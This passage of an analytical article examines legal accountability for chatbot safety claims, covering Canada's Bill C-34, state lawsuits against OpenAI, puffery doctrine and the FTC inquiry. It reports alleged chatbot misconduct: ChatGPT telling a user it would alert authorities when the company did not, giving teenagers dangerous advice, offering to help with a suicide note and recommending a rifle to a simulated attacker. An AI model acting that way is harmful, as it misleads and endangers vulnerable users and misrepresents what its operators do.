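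The bill would help people check a company's claims about police referrals more than it would help the police. Each chatbot's safety plan would have to describe the company's criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and state how many notifications the company made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The Commission would see all of this, but the public version would have to leave out the circumstances and any other detail that could prejudice an investigation.

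Researchers accredited by the Commission could request some of the data behind the plans. They could not request conversations between users and chatbots, because the inventory of data they can choose from excludes those conversations. They could not request the police notifications either.

Critics think the guidelines may become a duty in practice. An opinion article in The Epoch Times argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more chats and pass more of them to the police. The bill's line about proactive searches partly addresses this concern. However, the bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill, and direct the user to a service where they can talk to a person. A chatbot can't do that without automatically checking every message.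 The bill mostly leaves it to the company and later regulations to decide whether a person ever sees the result of that check.

The government's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the Charter rights that the bill engages. A law that authorises a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. Non-binding guidelines are probably easier to defend on that ground than a duty to hand over private chats, which may be one reason the government chose guidelines.

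In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would take up AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or another bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). The House of Commons debated C-34 in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. For chatbots, these include how many users a service needs before the law applies and what period each safety plan covers.

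By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can reject any amendment. Most of the debate is about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech, so the rules on police referrals may pass with little scrutiny. Law professor Emily Laidlaw, a witness, asked for the bill to specify what safety plans must address, including "interactive safeguards".

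If the committee does reopen that part of the bill, the most useful addition for checking claims would be a count of the users whom a company's staff considered reporting to the police but decided not to. This would be a small change to the plans, which would already count the users whom the company did report. Staff considered reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter in 2025 and decided not to, so a plan that met every requirement of the current bill could have left her out.

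## Lawsuits that treat safety claims as deceptive

A company can file every incident report the law requires and still overstate its chatbot's safety to customers. American states have long had consumer-protection laws against misleading customers, and between June and November 2026 at least eleven states used them to sue OpenAI over its statements about ChatGPT.

### How the law tests a safety claim

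In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office cites the Florida courts' test, under which a "representation, omission, or practice" is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to that consumer's detriment. Under Florida's act, courts must give great weight to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, interprets similar words.

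A court first looks at what the company told people, including what it implied or left out. A literally true sentence can still be deceptive if it leaves a false overall impression. Google writes that Gemini is "designed to not encourage real-world violence". A court would ask how an ordinary reader understands that sentence, and many readers would conclude that Gemini hardly ever encourages such violence. Google could reply that it wrote the sentence to answer a lawsuit, not to sell Gemini.

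Who counts as a reasonable consumer depends on the audience. An advert for parents is judged by how a reasonable parent would understand it, and the state doesn't have to find a parent who was misled. The claim must also be one that would probably affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that health and safety claims meet this test.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim, known as substantiation, before making the claim. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing showed 53%. States differ on whether a lack of substantiation is enough for a case by itself. Where it is, a state doesn't need to know how often ChatGPT fails teenagers, which is the biggest gap in the public record. It can instead ask what tests OpenAI had run on teenagers' accounts before advertising to their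 parents.

### Praise that no court will test

Companies often respond to these lawsuits by arguing that general praise of a product isn't a factual claim. Lawyers call such praise puffery, and courts reason that no sensible buyer relies on it. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. In 2020 another appeals court treated YouTube's statements about its commitment to free expression as opinion.

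Safety slogans don't always get this protection. In 2015 a federal judge in California let taxi companies sue Uber over the phrase "safest ride on the road", because riders could take it to mean that an Uber was measurably safer than a taxi. By that reasoning, OpenAI takes more of a legal risk when it calls its protections for teenagers "industry-leading" than when it calls safety a "top priority", because a comparison with rivals could disprove the first claim.

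The defence also encourages companies to make vague claims, because a state could try to disprove an exact failure rate. Courts can partly correct for this by considering what the company left out.

### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, naming five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a joint investigation by several states. Miller's *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (2026) reported that the states demanded internal documents, including some on the safety of minors.

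Eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of their demands extend beyond chatbots to limits on developing AI models that improve themselves. Texas sued nine days later. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) announces the largest claim so far, for $2.035 billion.

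| State | Filed in 2026 | Court | Statements the state attacks | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Highlands County | That ChatGPT is safe, reliable and adequately tested | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, court orders |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October 14 | A separate court in each state | Claims of safety, especially those made to parents | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages |
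| Texas | October 23 | Collin County | That ChatGPT is safe and reliable | No access for minors, outside approval of new models |
| Oregon | November 17 | Multnomah County | That ChatGPT is safe for children | $2.035 billion, stronger safeguards |

These suits are less independent than one might assume from their number. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight October suits share lawyers as well as text. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the Texas petition as alleging that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". Florida had used the same words in June. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Iowa relies partly on suits that bereaved parents had already filed. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Oregon's attorney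 general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in his state had led to the suit.

The attorneys general are also politicians. When Ken Paxton sued on behalf of Texas, he was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok. That is a reason to read the petition carefully, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's statements are true.

Oregon makes one of the more testable allegations. Its lawyers say that ChatGPT for Teens didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI had promised such alerts, but in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, the alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Oregon is probably wrong if it means that the alerts never work, but it has a good case if it means that parents couldn't rely on them as OpenAI had led them to expect.

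### Four statements in the Florida complaint

Florida's lawyers claim first-hand knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. They allege everything else "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but haven't established it first-hand. The left-hand column below is therefore better supported than the middle one.

| OpenAI's statement | Facts that Florida alleges against it | Do they conflict? |
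|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | Linking a parent's account is optional, and alerts come only in "limited situations" | Barely |
| ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default | The free version doesn't check ages, and ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice | Possibly, but most of the evidence is old |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | A senior safety researcher told the board that safety came third | Not directly |
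| A safety team would get 20% of OpenAI's computing power | The team got 1% to 2% | Yes, if both figures measure the same thing |

Florida opens its complaint with the first of these statements and replies, "Not so." But the phrase describes the designers' intent, and a control built with safety in mind can still be limited. Florida would have a stronger argument if it claimed that OpenAI left out something parents needed to know. Even then, the words "limited situations" appear to be OpenAI's own, and it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a limit it disclosed.

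The second statement, from a LinkedIn post aimed at families, is much closer to a factual claim because "by default" suggests that a teenager gets the protection without anyone switching it on. Florida says that ChatGPT has no way to verify a user's age. OpenAI says that it estimates ages and applies stronger filters to people who haven't logged in, and both could be true. The claim's accuracy depends on whether a 14-year-old who never gives her age gets the protections, which an outside tester could check in an afternoon. Florida instead cites Adam Raine's conversations and studies from 2025, which are weak evidence against a post that appears to date from 2026.

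Courts tend to call statements like "core to our mission" puffery, but there is evidence against this one. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control. He wrote to the board that product and revenue came first, with "alignment and safety coming third". If executives agreed with him in private while telling the public the opposite, a court might find the statement insincere. But Leike left in 2024, and Florida's lawyers copied the statement from OpenAI's website in June 2026, so OpenAI's priorities may have changed in between.

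The pledge of computing power should be the easiest to judge because it includes a number. Florida dates it to 2022 and describes it as 20% of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's announcement, in July 2023, promised only 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's total had since grown tenfold, 20% of the old total would be 2% of the new one, and both sides' figures could be right. However, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, so it is hard to see how the team could have received its four-year share. This is probably the clearest conflict of the four, but it may matter least to a consumer-protection court, since few parents choose a chatbot based on how much computing power a research team receives.

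Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its testing as adequate, and that it evaluated GPT-4o, the model Raine used, for one week instead of months. But the complaint doesn't quote any statement to consumers about how long testing took. The written framework it cites was for catastrophic risks, so following it fully might not have revealed how GPT-4o talked to a suicidal teenager.

The complaint's list of violent incidents and suicides includes a sharper contradiction. According to Florida, ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking in 2025 that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans for suicide, and then it didn't. In August of that year, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If the exchange is in the chat log, ChatGPT misdescribed the company's practice to someone who might have been relying on it. Florida doesn't include this among the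 five kinds of deception it lists, perhaps because OpenAI would argue that generated text isn't a company statement. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer about refunds.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI hasn't publicly responded to these statements individually. In June, it told the states investigating it that it took their concerns seriously and would "engage constructively". Its reply to the October suits lists safeguards it has built, and Newsroom America reports that these include ChatGPT for Teens, which launched in August. New safeguards are relevant to what a court should order now, but a statement made before August has to be judged against the protections that existed at the time.

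Some of OpenAI's arguments in private suits will help it less against a state's deception claim. It has argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, which matters in product liability law, but Florida's act covers "any good or service". It has also argued that it couldn't foresee a user's crime, but a state can win a deception claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any crime or death, because the violation is misleading the customer.

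Disclosure is probably a better defence. OpenAI has told the public that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. Florida objects that the adverts carry no such warning. The defence's strength depends on whether a parent who saw the advert would also have seen the warning, and few parents read a chatbot company's technical posts.

### How lawsuits bring records into the open

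Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. The state alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged self-harm in conversations from 2025. The public couldn't read the full complaint until an unredacted version came out in October. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws.

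Redactions of this kind are common. A state can demand a company's records before it sues, but the company usually hands them over on condition that they stay confidential. The state then blacks out the passages based on those records in the public copy of its complaint until the company agrees to release them or a judge orders it. Once the passages are public, a checker should find out whether any chats they quote came from a real user or an investigator, because investigators often open accounts in the name of an invented child.

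Evidence made public in one lawsuit can also be used in another. Florida's complaint quotes the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became public through Musk's suit against the company. It also quotes former board member Tasha McCauley, who described in court a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. OpenAI would hardly have volunteered this sworn testimony. But it came out because Musk was suing over the company's move away from being a nonprofit, so it contains little about how ChatGPT answers people in distress. Litigation brings out the records that the parties want to fight over, which may not be the ones a checker needs.

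### What the states selected

Lawyers for a state, like those for a family, choose evidence that helps them win. Florida alleges that ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in Raine's discussions of suicide. It doesn't mention OpenAI's claim, made in court six months earlier, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT wrote his suicide note, but in the excerpts PolitiFact described, ChatGPT offered to help with one.

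In another passage, Florida quotes ChatGPT recommending a rifle to someone who had referred to school shootings. Florida discloses only in a footnote that this person was a journalist simulating an attack. An attorney general's complaint is a good place to find evidence, but anyone using it should check the original source cited in each footnote.

### Why a court may never reach the question

No court appears to have decided yet whether any of OpenAI's safety statements was deceptive, and no jury appears to have returned a verdict in a suit over a chatbot's part in a death. The best-known ruling so far concerns Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a bereaved mother's claims go ahead and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Because a judge assumes at that point in a case that the alleged facts are true, Conway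 did not decide what the chatbot had said or whether Character.AI had misled anyone.

Nobody will decide that question in her case, because it was one of the five suits that Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026. The companies kept the terms private. Settling may have been the best result available to the families, since a trial would have meant years of argument over their children's messages. But it also ended their power to demand documents, so no more evidence will become public through these suits. A private settlement doesn't bind a state, and Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month.

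States also settle these lawsuits. Dozens of states sued Meta over children's safety in 2023, and almost three years later the company agreed to pay $18 billion, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The possible penalties give both sides a reason to settle. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and if a judge counted one million of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. OpenAI would have a strong reason to avoid that risk, and Florida would have a strong reason to accept a smaller but certain sum.

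A settlement can also make a company's internal records public. In a 1998 settlement with the states, the big American tobacco companies agreed to put millions of pages of internal documents online, and researchers still use them. The states suing OpenAI could ask for something similar, such as the company's test results for each model and the date of each safety claim. They would have to ask before signing, because OpenAI would have no reason to agree after paying.

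A case can end even earlier on procedural grounds. Florida takes more than two pages to explain why its courts have power over Altman and each of the five companies. It also says it is bringing no federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. If a judge found that the courts lacked power over a defendant, the case against that defendant would end before anyone compared a safety statement with a chat transcript. The negligence counts could fail for lack of proof that ChatGPT caused the violence, even if every quoted reply is genuine.

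Even if Florida wins, the court might not decide whether OpenAI's safety claims were false. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state brought ten counts, and several, such as unfair practices and public nuisance, don't depend on a false statement. A court could find that OpenAI acted unfairly by letting children use ChatGPT without checking their ages, and never rule on whether ChatGPT was as safe as the company said. Headlines would probably present either kind of ruling as a verdict on ChatGPT's safety, so a checker should check which counts the court decided.

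### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025, without suing, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Google's parent Alphabet, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after launch, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. With the answers, the FTC could compare what each company knew with what it advertised.

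More than a year later, the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings from its chatbot study. It began a study of social media companies under the same power in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. That report mostly described what "some" or "most" companies did, without naming them. If the chatbot study follows the same pattern, parents may learn around 2029 that some companies advertised protections they had barely tested, but not which ones. The FTC could still use what it learns to open a case against a named company, which would then have to defend its claims.
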